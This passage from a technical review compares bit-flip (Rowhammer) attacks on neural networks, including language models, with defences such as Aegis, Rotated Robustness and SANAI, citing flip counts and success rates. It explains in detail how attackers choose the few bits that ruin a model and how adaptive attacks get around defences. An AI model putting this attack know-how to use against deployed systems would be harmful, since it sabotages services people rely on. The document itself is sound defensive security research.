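| Progressive bit search, untargeted | ResNet-20 | 541 flips instead of 28 (ratio 19.3) |
| T-BFA, one class redirected to another | Binary network | About 5 times as many flips |
| TBT, backdoor | Binary network | 50 flips instead of 206 (ratio 0.24) |
| Sign-bit flips | ResNet-18 | 5 flips cut accuracy by 90.35% |

The rows cover different models and attack goals, so they don't measure the same thing, but they do show that binarisation doesn't always make attacks about 20 times harder. Rakin and colleagues kept their attack success rate above 97% on the binary network with a few dozen flips at most, and needed only about twice as many flips against a network trained with the clustering penalty. They also brought an undefended model down to 10% accuracy by sending all inputs to one class, which took a seventh of the flips that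 the ordinary untargeted search needed. The untargeted search is the standard baseline, so that baseline far overstates the minimum number of flips needed to ruin a model.

The sign-bit result in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* is the strongest evidence against binarisation as a defence. One flip barely changed accuracy and two cut it by only 12.9%, but three cut it by 60.7%. A flip in a binarised model still reverses the weight's sign, and the paper concludes that binarisation alone gives negligible protection.

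Binarisation can also reduce the number of bits an attacker is able to flip, which a count of the flips an attack needs does not capture. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, assume that an attacker can flip at most one bit in each page of memory, and a binary network fills fewer pages. In their test the attacker could flip at most 65 bits, too few to plant their backdoor, and they judged binarisation an effective defence against their attack. They add that it may fail against attackers without that physical limit. The clustering penalty, which leaves the model at its full size, did not protect their ResNet-32 from accuracy loss or targeted errors.

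### The price of an exact bit

Bit flips can differ greatly in difficulty. Abumandour and colleagues give figures of 0.26% for one exact bit and at least 94.8% for any target bit. Tests that count flips usually ignore this difference and treat every flip as equally easy.

One gigabyte, counted as 2³⁰ bytes, holds about 8.6 billion bits, of which about 86 are vulnerable at a rate of one in 100 million. A page has 32,768 bits. Suppose the attacker needs to flip one particular bit, which sits at a fixed position within its page, and can try the page anywhere in that gigabyte. Each vulnerable cell has a 1 in 32,768 chance of sitting at the right position, so the chance that any of them does is about

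86 / 32,768 = 0.0026.

Now suppose that any of 1,100 bits in the page will do. Each vulnerable cell is then useful with probability 1,100/32,768, or about 3.4%, and the chance that at least one of the 86 is useful is

1 − (1 − 0.034)^86 ≈ 0.95.

This difference is why CoarseHammer can work on memory where attacks that need exact bits fail.

The calculation assumes that vulnerable cells are scattered evenly and that the attacker can place the page freely. Abumandour and colleagues had less control on a real machine, which for one small image network was equivalent to having 7.5 times less memory to search. With 7.5 times fewer vulnerable cells, the 0.95 in the example would drop to about 0.32. Landing a flip is also only one step towards ruining the model. Even so, a budget of "20 flips" is incomplete unless the tester states whether the flips must be exact and how vulnerable the memory is.

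### Is a dozen flips a realistic ceiling?

Gongye and colleagues base their ceiling of about a dozen flips partly on the limit of one flip per page. They add that preparing hundreds of memory rows would take days or weeks.

Even on ResNet-20, which fills 68 pages, a limit of one flip per page allows more than twice the 28 flips that progressive bit search needs, so a limit of a dozen does not follow from it. The number of flips allowed also rises with the size of the model. The ResNet-18 in the paper's own tests has 11.69 million parameters and would fill over 2,800 pages at 8 bits. The page limit is more useful to a defender who binarises. Stored at one bit per weight, ResNet-20 would fit into about 9 pages, so the limit would allow only about 9 flips, far fewer than 541.

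The argument about time is stronger, but the estimates vary widely. At half a minute per row, which is within the range Gongye and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper, 300 rows take two and a half hours. Their estimate of days or weeks presumably includes the time needed to find suitable memory first. An attacker may have to find it only once, and can spread the flips over a long period if nobody reloads the model.

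Newer measurements also weaken the claim about pages. Abumandour and colleagues flipped about 449 bits in a language model across roughly 126 pages, or 3.6 per page. However, they had selected memory that flipped easily, and an attacker who needs exact bits would do worse. A dozen is still a plausible limit on exact flips in a quick attack on ordinary memory, but it is out of date as a limit on flips of any kind.

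A small budget can also make weak models look safe if the tester pairs it with an extreme goal. Hector and colleagues' five VGG-11 models have no defence, yet an attacker with 12 flips would on average fail to bring any of them to 11% accuracy. The same 12 flips are more than enough to bring all five below 50%. Testers who adopt a small budget need to report the damage done within it, as well as whether the attacker reached chance accuracy.

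### Comparing added attack rounds across papers

In their 2025 paper on ObfusBFA, Yan and colleagues rank defences by how many more rounds an untargeted attacker needs to have the same effect. The comparison uses ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and includes DeepShuffle, which shuffles channels, and RREC, which rotates the order of the bits within the weights.

| Defence | Reported increase in attack rounds | Equivalent effort ratio |
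|---|---|---|
| DeepShuffle | 571% | 6.7 |
| RREC | 1,452% | 15.5 |
| ObfusBFA | 160,831% | 1,609 |

On these figures ObfusBFA is about 100 times as strong as RREC, but the figures don't all come from the same attack under the same budget. Yan and colleagues took the numbers for rival defences from those defences' own papers, because the source code for some of them was unavailable. Luo and colleagues tested DeepShuffle mainly against Deep-Dup's black-box search, whereas Yan and colleagues used progressive bit search, and a round is a different unit in each.

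Limits on how long an attack runs also distort the ranking. DeepShuffle's main tests stopped after 1,000 rounds. If an attack on the undefended model took 100 rounds, the largest increase these tests could measure would be 900%, however good the defence. A team that runs the attack for longer can report a larger increase for the same defence.

Yan and colleagues also do not describe the run that produced the 160,831% figure. Their main test used 30 flips on ResNet-20. If those 30 flips were the baseline and each round flips one bit, the attack on the defended model would have needed about 48,000 rounds, enough to flip roughly 2% of its weight bits. Their adaptive attacks were far smaller. Flipping every bit within 11 positions of each of 30 chosen bits makes at most 690 flips.

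In the same row of their comparison, Yan and colleagues report a mitigation rate of 100% for ObfusBFA. If the attacker succeeded after 1,609 times as many rounds, the defence only delayed the attack. If the attacker never succeeded, the number of rounds can be only a lower bound. Both entries could be correct if the mitigation rate refers to a smaller limit on rounds, but the paper doesn't give one. Ranking the three defences would require running the same attacks on the same trained model, with the same limit on rounds.

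## Attackers without the model's weights or data

Progressive bit search needs the model's weights and some test data. Researchers have tested whether keeping both private protects a model by withholding one piece of information after another from the attacker and looking for a substitute.

### Without data

An attacker who has the weights but no data can make artificial inputs from the model itself. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) does this using the batch-normalisation layers found in many image networks. These layers rescale the values that pass through them and store the mean and variance of those values from training. The attacker gives random-noise images random labels, then adjusts the pixels until the values inside the network match the stored statistics and the network assigns each image its label. Progressive bit search then runs on these images in place of real data.

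On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, four flips cut the average accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.96% to 13.94%. Ghavami and colleagues also compared artificial and real images after 30 flips:

| Network and dataset | Before the attack | Artificial images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 3.6% | 3.94% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.34% | 11.05% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.63% | 15.08% | 10.1% |
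| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

The attack was weaker without data in three of the four cases, but every model still lost most of its accuracy. The method depends on statistics stored in the batch normalisation layers. Some deployment software merges these layers into neighbouring ones, so an attacker who has only the deployed copy may not be able to recover the statistics.

### Without data or the ability to run the model

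The attacker in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* can read and change the stored weights but cannot run the model, and so cannot compute gradients. This attacker ranks weights by size instead. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of a small change Δ to a weight w depends mainly on the curvature H of the loss, and is about ½HΔ². Reversing the sign of w changes it by −2w, which gives

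increase in loss ≈ 2Hw².

If the curvature is similar across a layer, reversing the largest weights does the most harm. The attacker therefore flips the sign bits of the largest weights in the first ten layers. In image networks, the attacker flips at most one sign bit per filter, because two flips in the same filter can partly cancel out.

According to the paper, 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their original accuracy after ten such flips. The figures for ResNet-50 are inconsistent: after eight flips, the loss is 99.7% in one table and 40.8% in another. An attacker who can run the model once, on random noise, can improve the ranking. With the improved ranking, a single flip cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 by 99.4%. Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 0% on a set of 50 mathematics problems.

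The same paper considers several defences besides binarisation. Weight scaling multiplies each stored weight by a constant c and divides by c before use, which shrinks any error of a fixed size. Dividing by c does not correct a reversed sign, since −cw/c = −w, and the attack did as much damage as before. DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer codeword, so that the system can correct small errors. An attacker who can observe the decoded values can look for flips that produce a valid codeword for a weight of the opposite sign. This takes at least two flips per weight instead of one, so the code makes the attack somewhat harder.

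The ranking can also help a defender choose which weights to guard. When progressive bit search flipped up to ten bits, protecting about 1% of the parameters reduced the average accuracy loss from 88.87% to zero on ResNet-18 and from 93.87% to 1.30% on ResNet-50. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.30%, although the paper describes the protection as nullifying the attack on every model tried.

### With only part of the weights

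An attacker may recover only some of the stored bits. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) presents B3FA, an attack designed for this case that needs the architecture but no data. Most weights in a trained network are small, so the attacker fills in the missing bits of each weight to bring it as close to zero as possible. The attacker then scores each filter by the size of its weights, adjusted for the number of weights, and flips the sign bit of the largest weight in the highest-scoring filter.

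With 80% of the bits recovered, 20 flips cut the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 from 69.84% to 8.1%. With 60% recovered, the same number of flips cut it to about 50%. The larger ResNet-50 lost accuracy more slowly, and at 60% recovery it was still about 40% accurate after 100 flips. Hiding part of the weights therefore gives some protection, but this protection shrinks quickly as the attacker recovers more bits.

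Ghavami and colleagues also gave progressive bit search 90% of ResNet-50's bits and some real data. It reduced accuracy by at most 2% with 100 flips, while B3FA reduced it by 44% with 20. However, they filled the gaps in progressive bit search's copy of the model with random bits, which weakens the comparison as evidence against the method. If 10% of the bits are missing and half of the guesses are wrong, about one weight in 20 has the wrong top bit, an error of half its range, so the search began with a badly damaged copy. Running the same search on a copy with the gaps filled towards zero would have shown whether the method or the guesses caused the failure.

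### With a public model as a stand-in

Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, present an attack on language models that they say requires no weights, gradients or data. They mean the victim's own weights and data. The attacker knows the victim's architecture, downloads a public model that shares it, and runs public data through that stand-in. They select the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it, and score each weight in the layer as

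score = size of the weight × size of the inputs it receives.

Both factors come from the stand-in. The attacker tries flipping the top bit of each high-scoring weight in the stand-in, records the positions where a flip does the most damage, and flips the bits at the same positions in the victim. The attacker must therefore also know where the victim's memory holds those weights and be able to flip those exact bits.

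The tests covered six public models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Between 1 and 24 flips generally reduced their scores on multiple-choice benchmarks to near the level of guessing. A single flip reduced the score of a 4-bit Llama 2 7B from 39.51% to 23.5% on MMLU, an exam where guessing among the four options scores 25%. An attacker who wants to redirect answers instead of ruining them also needs test questions from the victim's task.

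Almalky and colleagues found the positions with one question set and showed that the same flips ruined performance on others, so the attack does not depend on the victim's data. It is less clear whether the attack works on different weights, because the victims were also public models and the paper reports no test on a private fine-tune. There is no obvious reason why two models with the same architecture but separate training would have their most important weights in the same places, so the stand-in probably has to be the model that the company fine-tuned.

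Almalky and colleagues also protected the weights their search had found in Mistral 7B and then searched again. The attack needed more flips in each round. Yao and colleagues saw no marked weakening of the attack over ten rounds of a similar test on VGG-16, but their search covered the whole network. Almalky and colleagues' search covers a single layer and may run out of good targets sooner.

### With only outputs and timing

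The black-box attacker in Deep-Dup, by Rakin and colleagues, has no stand-in either, only the model's output scores, some test data and the timing of weight transfers. This attacker can treat the weights as one long numbered list and look for the positions where a fault does the most damage. Deep-Dup does this by differential evolution, a general method of search by trial and error:

1. Choose a set of random positions, cause a fault at each in turn, and measure how much worse the outputs become.
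2. Combine existing positions into new ones. The simplest rule takes three positions a, b and c and computes a + α(b − c), where α is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Try the new positions on the running model, and keep a new one if it does more damage than the one it would replace.
4. After a fixed number of repetitions, adopt the most damaging fault and begin searching for the next.

At first the positions are far apart, so the differences b − c are large and the search ranges over the whole network. As the surviving positions gather in sensitive regions, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The method still works when faults are unreliable, because it scores each attempt by its measured effect. In separate measurements, the two ways of causing faults worked in 84.84% and 58.91% of attempts.

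Rakin and colleagues ran the black-box attack on real hardware. After 26 rounds, a ResNet-50 misclassified every picture of an ostrich, and its overall accuracy had fallen from 72.97% to 46.96%. On the object detector YOLOv2, 30 rounds reduced the standard detection-quality score from 0.428 to 0.06. The attack depended on choosing the right positions for the faults. On VGG-11, 100 random faults reduced accuracy only from 90.23% to 90.04%, while 77 chosen ones reduced it to 10.94%.

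These counts include only the faults that the attacker adopted. The black-box search used 100 repetitions per round, and the rules in step 2 produce four new candidates per repetition, so 26 rounds would involve about 10,400 trial faults on a live service. An operator who monitors output quality would have many chances to notice.

Rakin and colleagues also tested whether reordering the weights before sending them to the chip would stop the search. The undamaged ResNet-20 in this test had an accuracy of 90.77%.

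| Order of the weights | Attack rounds | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 28 | 10.94% |
| Shuffled once, then fixed | 26 | 11.0% |
| Reshuffled before every transfer | 180 | 53.3% |
| Random faults without a search | 180 | 87.9% |

A fixed shuffle did not help, because the attacker can search without knowing the original order. The same shuffle would probably defeat a replayed attack. Reshuffling every time, the idea behind DeepShuffle, slowed the search considerably, but the attacker still did far more damage than random faults.

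About 80% of the vulnerable weights that the search found in ResNet-20 were in three layers. Protecting those layers raised the number of rounds needed for a targeted attack only from 14 to 29.

### CoarseHammer: any bit in a sensitive tensor

The attackers described so far all try to find particular weights. In CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, the attacker instead uses the model's architecture to identify a few small tensors, then accepts a flip of any bit inside them.

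These tensors are sensitive because a quantised model does not store everything in 8 bits. To compute one output, a layer multiplies many 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds up the products. The total can be far too large for 8 bits, so the software stores both the total and the bias added to it as 32-bit integers. In language models, the normalisation weights, which rescale values between layers, often remain in floating point rather than 8 bits.

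Flipping the bit at position k of a 32-bit bias changes it by 2^k steps. For k = 20 that is 1,048,576 steps, while the largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers is 128 × 128 = 16,384. The flip therefore has the same effect as adding 64 of these largest products, whatever the input, and can hold a whole channel at the limit of its range. Flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps, and the effect depends on the input the weight multiplies.

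Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time and recorded the squared change in the network's raw output scores. In the six image and speech networks they tested, a flip in a typical bias tensor caused a change 65 to 12,000 times as large as a flip in a typical 8-bit tensor. In ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an 8-bit tensor did not reduce it.

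They then simulated the full attack on those six networks and four language models, assuming that every bit the attacker selected would flip. For every model, random flips within the high-precision tensors reduced accuracy to chance in at least 81.5% of runs. The median number of flips in successful runs was highest for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 24. ResNet50 had the highest median of the other networks, at 14.

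CoarseHammer often needed fewer flips than progressive bit search, even though progressive bit search used the weights and test data. On four of the networks, progressive bit search took 6 to 19 flips to reach chance accuracy, while the median successful CoarseHammer run took 2 to 4.

### Where few memory cells can flip

Abumandour and colleagues also compared CoarseHammer with progressive bit search, DeepHammer and B3FA on the six image and speech networks, simulating memory in which few cells can flip. When only one cell in 100 million could flip, CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network, while the other three attacks never did so.

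Progressive bit search and B3FA failed because they fixed their lists of bits in advance, and few of those bits could be flipped. DeepHammer searched only among bits that could be flipped, and at the two lowest rates of vulnerable cells it flipped more bits than CoarseHammer on every network. It still failed, so CoarseHammer's advantage comes from its choice of tensors as well as from how easy they are to hit. CoarseHammer's margin also depends on the goal. When success meant losing only a tenth of the original accuracy, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in 4 of the 24 combinations of network and memory.

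Abumandour and colleagues also ran CoarseHammer on a desktop computer against nine of the ten models. With a modest amount of prepared memory, the median attack reduced all four language models to chance accuracy on MMLU (25%). Four of the other five networks fell to or near chance, and ResNet50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. Stray flips crashed the program in fewer than 3% of runs on the image and speech networks and in none on the language models.

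Changing the weights did not reliably stop the attack. In one test, the victim fine-tuned its model for 50 epochs while the attacker flipped up to four bits per epoch. Accuracy fell to chance in every run on four of the six networks. Training repaired some of the damage on the other two, but 92% of ResNet18 runs and 44% of ResNet50 runs still reached chance. Storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits did not help, because it left the sensitive tensors unchanged. On the two ResNets and the language model tested this way, the attack succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs.

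### When random flips are harmless

Many defences assume that random bit flips do little damage. Abumandour and colleagues confirmed this for flips spread evenly over all the parameter bits. After up to 64 such flips, median accuracy had barely changed for five of the six image and speech networks they tested. The sixth, a small speech network called DS-CNN, fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs.

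DS-CNN differs from the others in how much of its memory is sensitive. If high-precision tensors hold a share f of a model's bits, the chance that at least one of n random flips hits them is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 64 random flips, the chance that at least one lands in a sensitive tensor is about 12% for the network with 0.2% of its bits in such tensors, the lowest share among the six. For DS-CNN, where the share is 9.7%, the chance is over 99%. Random flips are therefore harmless mainly because they usually miss the sensitive tensors. When Abumandour and colleagues confined random flips to those tensors, the same networks collapsed.

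Random flips can disable a language model even when they miss the sensitive tensors. The 8-bit quantised weights hold over 99.96% of the model's bits, so 64 random flips would hit a bit outside them in fewer than 3% of runs. Yet random flips reduced the models to chance accuracy in up to 12.5% of runs, so in the worst case most of the failures must have come from flips in the quantised weights.

The number format also affects how much damage random flips do. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 70% accuracy after 27 random sign flips in its first five blocks, but one random flip of a top exponent bit in the same blocks reduced it to 6%. But 100,000 random sign flips reduced the accuracy of 16 of the 48 image classifiers by at least half.

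The premise must therefore specify where the random flips can land, how many there are, and how the model stores the numbers they hit. A defence can rely on the premise with some justification if it scatters an attacker's flips over the whole model, but not if it scatters them only within a bias tensor.

### Defences tested against CoarseHammer

Abumandour and colleagues tested CoarseHammer against two defences that other researchers had designed for temporary faults. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced the first, range restriction, also known as Ranger. Ranger records the largest values that parts of the network produce on training data and clips anything larger. In the original tests, it reduced the share of faults that changed a classifier's answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. Those faults were random errors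 in the processor's calculations, and Chen and colleagues assumed that other mechanisms protected the memory.

Ranger's range restriction did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six image and speech networks. An 8-bit network already clips its values, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were the same as the existing ones. A damaged channel stuck at its limit is still within the permitted range. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed at 96.8% or more on the other five networks.

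The second defence was *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020). A small checker model processes each input alongside the main model. If their answers differ, the main model processes the input again, and the system accepts its second answer. This works if the fault has disappeared by then, but a flipped bit in a stored weight or bias stays flipped. Li and colleagues argued that an attacker would not have time to cause the same fault twice in a row, since a Rowhammer attack takes minutes to prepare, but with a stored weight or bias the attacker only needs to cause it once.

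Abumandour and colleagues tested the DeepDyve defence by flipping 20 bits in the main model and 20 in the checker, which was half the main model's size. DeepDyve then flagged over 96% of inputs, compared with 9% in normal operation, but running the damaged model again did not restore the correct answers. The rise in flagged inputs still made the attack easy to detect, and an operator who responded by loading a clean copy of the model could limit the damage.

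### Defences they discussed but did not test

Abumandour and colleagues argue that several other defences would fail as well. HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient-based search would attack, NeuroPots lures such a search towards decoy weights, and RADAR protects the top bits of 8-bit weights. CoarseHammer uses no gradients and does not change the 8-bit weights. The argument is convincing where a defence does not cover the biases, since a check cannot detect changes to data it never reads. Extending the check to the biases might add little overhead, because they are so small.

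The argument is weaker for defences that move parameters around. HammerDodger's shuffling probably leaves a bias in the same small tensor, where flipping any bit is enough, although its integrity monitor might detect the damage. ObfusBFA's dummy operations could move the whole tensor. A CoarseHammer attacker does not need to flip an exact bit but still has to hit the tensor, and might miss if the tensor moved at the wrong moment. Only an experiment on the defended models can settle either case.

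### What a black-box test can show about a defence

If a black-box attack defeats a defence, better-informed attackers can defeat it too, because they can use the same attack. A failed black-box attack is much weaker evidence about a defence, because the attacker may have used a poor substitute for the missing information, as with the randomly filled copy in the B3FA comparison, or may have stopped too early. Rakin and colleagues' search had reached 53.3% accuracy after 180 rounds against constant reshuffling, but a longer search might have reached a different accuracy.

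A defence that has been through a white-box test still needs black-box tests, because a test covers only the attacks that the tester runs. This is true even though an attacker with the weights can in principle do everything that one without them can. Progressive bit search, a white-box attack, usually considers only weights, and on four networks it needed more flips than an attack that picked bits at random from the right tensors. White-box researchers can correct this by including the other parameters. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), for example, treats biases as open to attack.

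In the simplest black-box test, which is also one of the most useful, the tester flips random bits in one kind of tensor at a time, including any kind the defence does not cover, and records the accuracy after each flip. The test requires no gradients or search, and it checks whether random flips are as harmless as the defence's designers assumed.

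## Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and chooses the attack to suit it. With a budget of B flips, an adaptive attack uses the flips that do the most damage to the defended system, while a replayed attack uses those that do the most damage to the undefended model.

The defended system includes everything between the stored bits and the final answer, such as extra exits, error correction and alarms. An attacker facing a detector therefore has to do damage without setting off the alarm. If the defence has a secret the attacker doesn't know, the attacker looks for flips that do the most damage on average across the secret's possible values.

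An attack is adaptive only if its search takes the defence into account. An attacker who knows how the defence works but runs the same search as before has not adapted the attack. Giving a replayed attack a larger budget does not make it adaptive either, because the attacker still chooses the extra flips for the wrong objective.

The demand for adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. They concluded that such tests cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. Bit-flip researchers have since adopted the practice. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives its attackers full knowledge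 of the defence's design and code, and *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives one of its attackers the defence's algorithm and all its settings. The attackers in these papers still differ widely in what they optimise.

### Aegis and its random exits

Aegis, the defence by Wang and colleagues, hardens a finished network without changing its weights. It attaches small classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers. For each query, the system draws three to five exits and returns the answer of the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. If none passes, it returns the answer of the last exit drawn. Wang and colleagues also flip the bits with the largest gradients in a copy of the network and train the exits on the damaged copy's outputs, so that they learn to answer correctly despite such damage.

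Aegis was tested against the backdoor attacks TBT and ProFlip and against TA-LBF, which makes the model misclassify one chosen image. TBT and TA-LBF change only the final layer, while ProFlip can change any layer. In their original form, all three attacks measure success at the network's final output, so an image classified at an earlier exit may be unaffected.

For the adaptive versions, Wang and colleagues added every exit to the loss that the attacker minimises. In the case of TBT, let x be an image with correct label l, let x + Δ be the same image with the backdoor pattern, and let t be the label the attacker wants. The new loss is

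loss = sum over all exits of [error on (x, l) + error on (x + Δ, t)].

Minimising this objective makes every exit classify ordinary images correctly and assign marked images the label t. If the attacker can flip enough bits to corrupt all the exits, the attack works whichever exit the system draws.

The table gives average attack success rates over eight combinations of network and dataset, with about 50 flips per attack. "Fixed exits" is a network with the same exits but no random draw or special training. Each image leaves it at the first exit with high enough confidence.

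| Attack | No defence | Fixed exits, original attack | Fixed exits, adaptive attack | Aegis, original attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 79.7% | 38.0% | 72.1% | 17.4% | 40.6% |
| TA-LBF | 80.9% | 26.0% | 93.4% | 9.6% | 31.3% |
| ProFlip | 88.4% | 52.6% | 74.7% | 22.1% | 36.8% |

Fixed exits are a poor defence against an attacker who takes them into account. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, the success rate of TA-LBF was 1.1% with the original attack and 89.3% with the adaptive one. The exits were predictable, with over 75% of images leaving through just three of them on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100. Aegis spreads images almost evenly across its exits, and the adaptive attacks weaken its protection but do not eliminate it. Its worst result was against TA-LBF on ResNet-32 with CIFAR-10, where the success rate rose from 6.3% to 60.8%.

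These experiments also show that a better objective can help an attacker more than a bigger budget of bit flips. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, the original TBT and TA-LBF stayed below 13% even with 500 flips, while the adaptive versions both reached 44.8% with 50.

Wang and colleagues also tried confining ProFlip to the first three hidden layers. They judged this attack ineffective, but it succeeded more often than the adaptive ProFlip in six of the eight cases, with a success rate of up to 51.7%. It was also easier to notice, because it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 28 percentage points. The adaptive ProFlip could have chosen the same layers but usually did worse, so its search was missing the flips with the highest success rate. The adaptive figures for Aegis are therefore a minimum for what an attacker with this knowledge could achieve.

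Aegis also slowed progressive bit search, although it was designed to stop targeted attacks. On CIFAR-100, the number of flips needed to reach chance accuracy rose from 7 to 269 for ResNet-32 but only from 39 to 79 for VGG-16.

### Rotating the weights of a language model

Rotated Robustness hardens language models by addressing one reason single flips can be so harmful. Each weight in a layer multiplies one channel of the layer's input, and a few channels carry far larger values than the rest. In OPT-125M, a small language model, Liu and Chen traced catastrophic single flips to a channel whose values reached about 6, while values in the surrounding channels typically stayed within 0.2 of zero. An error in a weight that multiplies that channel has about 30 times the effect of the same error elsewhere.

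The defence multiplies the layer's inputs X by a matrix Q and its weights W by the transpose of Q:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

Q is orthogonal (QQᵀ is the identity matrix), so the output stays the same apart from rounding. The rotation spreads a large channel's contribution over 2^d positions and divides its size at each by 2^(d/2). With d = 8, a value of 6 becomes 256 values of 0.375, so no single weight has much influence any more.

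Liu and Chen measured damage by perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They counted a model as having failed once its perplexity passed 100. For comparison, the undamaged OPT-125M scored about 25 and the undamaged Llama-2-7B about 5. They tested three attackers:

| Attacker | What the attacker did | Undefended models | Rotated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | Flipped 3 in 10,000 weight bits at random, 1,000 trials on each of four models | Failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials | No failures |
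| Knows the stored weights and their gradients | Ran progressive bit search afresh on each model, up to 100 flips | All eight failed after 2 to 18 flips | Two failed, after 79 and 99 flips; six did not fail |
| Also knows the rotation | Worked out how to reproduce a known one-bit failure | 1 flip | 1,906 to 12,197 flips on three models |

The progressive bit search was a fair test because Liu and Chen ran it on the rotated weights and recomputed the gradients after every flip. It counts as an adaptive attack because of its objective, even though the attacker did not know the details of the rotation.

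On OPT-125M, the attacker who knew everything did worse than progressive bit search, using 1,906 flips when progressive bit search passed the threshold after 79. The two results are not quite comparable, because the larger attack raised perplexity to 2,870. The gap arose because the best-informed attacker had to recreate one failure of the undefended model, whereas an attacker who knows Q could use it to look for new weak points. Liu and Chen acknowledge that 1,906 flips is not a lower bound on what a defence-aware attack needs.

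The results on small models also depend on a setting that controls how widely the rotation mixes the channels. After 100 flips, SmolLM2-360M had a perplexity of 33 with the setting chosen for small models and over 3 million with the one chosen for large models. Liu and Chen justify these choices by the models' performance under the same kind of attack, so testing with a new attack or a new small model would be a better check.

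All three attackers could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights of the linear layers. They could not change the normalisation weights, which CoarseHammer targets in language models, or the stored parameters of the rotation.

### How SANAI corrects errors

SANAI, by Rahaman and colleagues, repairs the weights when the system loads them but leaves the model itself as fragile as before. It protects the top bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers with check bits, which it hides in less sensitive layers and scrambles with a secret key. In most of the tests against attackers, the top four bits of each weight in a group of G weights form a message. The message and its check bits make a codeword, and the decoder can recover the message exactly if at most t bits of the codeword are wrong.

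The code for language models uses G = 12 and t = 12, with 48 message bits and 88 check bits per codeword. A lighter code against attacks on image classifiers uses G = 24 and t = 4, with 96 message bits and 32 check bits.

If neighbouring weights share a codeword, an attacker can defeat the light code with five flips in one small region. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use the key to shuffle the order in which weights enter codewords. If π(i) is the shuffled position of weight i within its layer, the weight belongs to codeword number π(i)/G, rounded down. The weights stay where they are in memory. An attacker can still flip bits in any chosen weight but, without the key, cannot tell which other weights share its codeword.

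Flips by an attacker without the key fall into codewords like balls thrown at random into bins. With F flips and M codewords, Rahaman and colleagues show that the expected number of errors in the worst-hit codeword grows no faster than

F/M + log M / log log M.

If each of 1,000 codewords can correct four errors, a codeword fails only when at least five flips land in it. Ten flips contain 252 possible sets of five, and the chance that all five flips in a given set land in the same codeword is 1/1000⁴. The chance that any codeword fails is therefore at most 252 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 4 billion. With 400 flips, there are about 83 billion sets of five, and the limit rises to about 8%.

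Both calculations assume that every flip hits a different weight. But an attacker can flip all four protected bits of one weight, and these always share a codeword, whatever the key. The light code corrects at most four errors per codeword, so one more damaged weight in the same codeword breaks it. In the example with 1,000 codewords, if an attacker damages 38 weights this way (152 flips), there is about an even chance that at least two share a codeword. Only the errors in the broken codeword go uncorrected, which is still far from ruining a model, but the bound does not cover every attacker who lacks the key.

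Rahaman and colleagues tested image classifiers with 500-flip attacks. These were replayed attacks, because progressive bit search chose the flips without taking the correction into account. In the ResNet tests, 76% to 100% of the flips landed on protected weights. Some models still failed even though no codeword exceeded its correction limit. ResNet-18 on ImageNet fell to 1.5% accuracy because the remaining flips damaged the 90% of the model that SANAI did not protect in this test. EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.3%, which is about chance. An adaptive attacker would target the unprotected weights from the start.

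### Three attackers against SANAI

On language models, Rahaman and colleagues tested three attackers who took the defence into account. The first, which they called adaptive, used a version of AttentionBreaker, an attack that flips the sign bits of important weights, and judged each set of flips by the model's loss after correction. Flipping all 16,056 candidate sign bits in Qwen2-0.5B, or over 1.17 million in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, left the corrected model identical to the original.

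Another attacker knew the code and flipped two bits in some weights, which makes it possible to put 13 errors into a codeword when the code can correct only 12. The outcome depended on what this attacker knew about how weights were grouped into codewords. When the grouping used the keyed shuffle and the attacker lacked the key, 1,300 errors had no effect on Qwen2-0.5B, because no codeword received more than three. The table gives the perplexity after correction when the attacker knew the grouping, either because a public layout put neighbouring weights in the same codeword or because the attacker held the key. Without damage, the perplexity is 17.65 for Qwen2-0.5B and 14.20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

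| Errors | Qwen2-0.5B, public layout | Qwen2-0.5B, attacker holds the key | Llama-3.2-1B, public layout | Llama-3.2-1B, attacker holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
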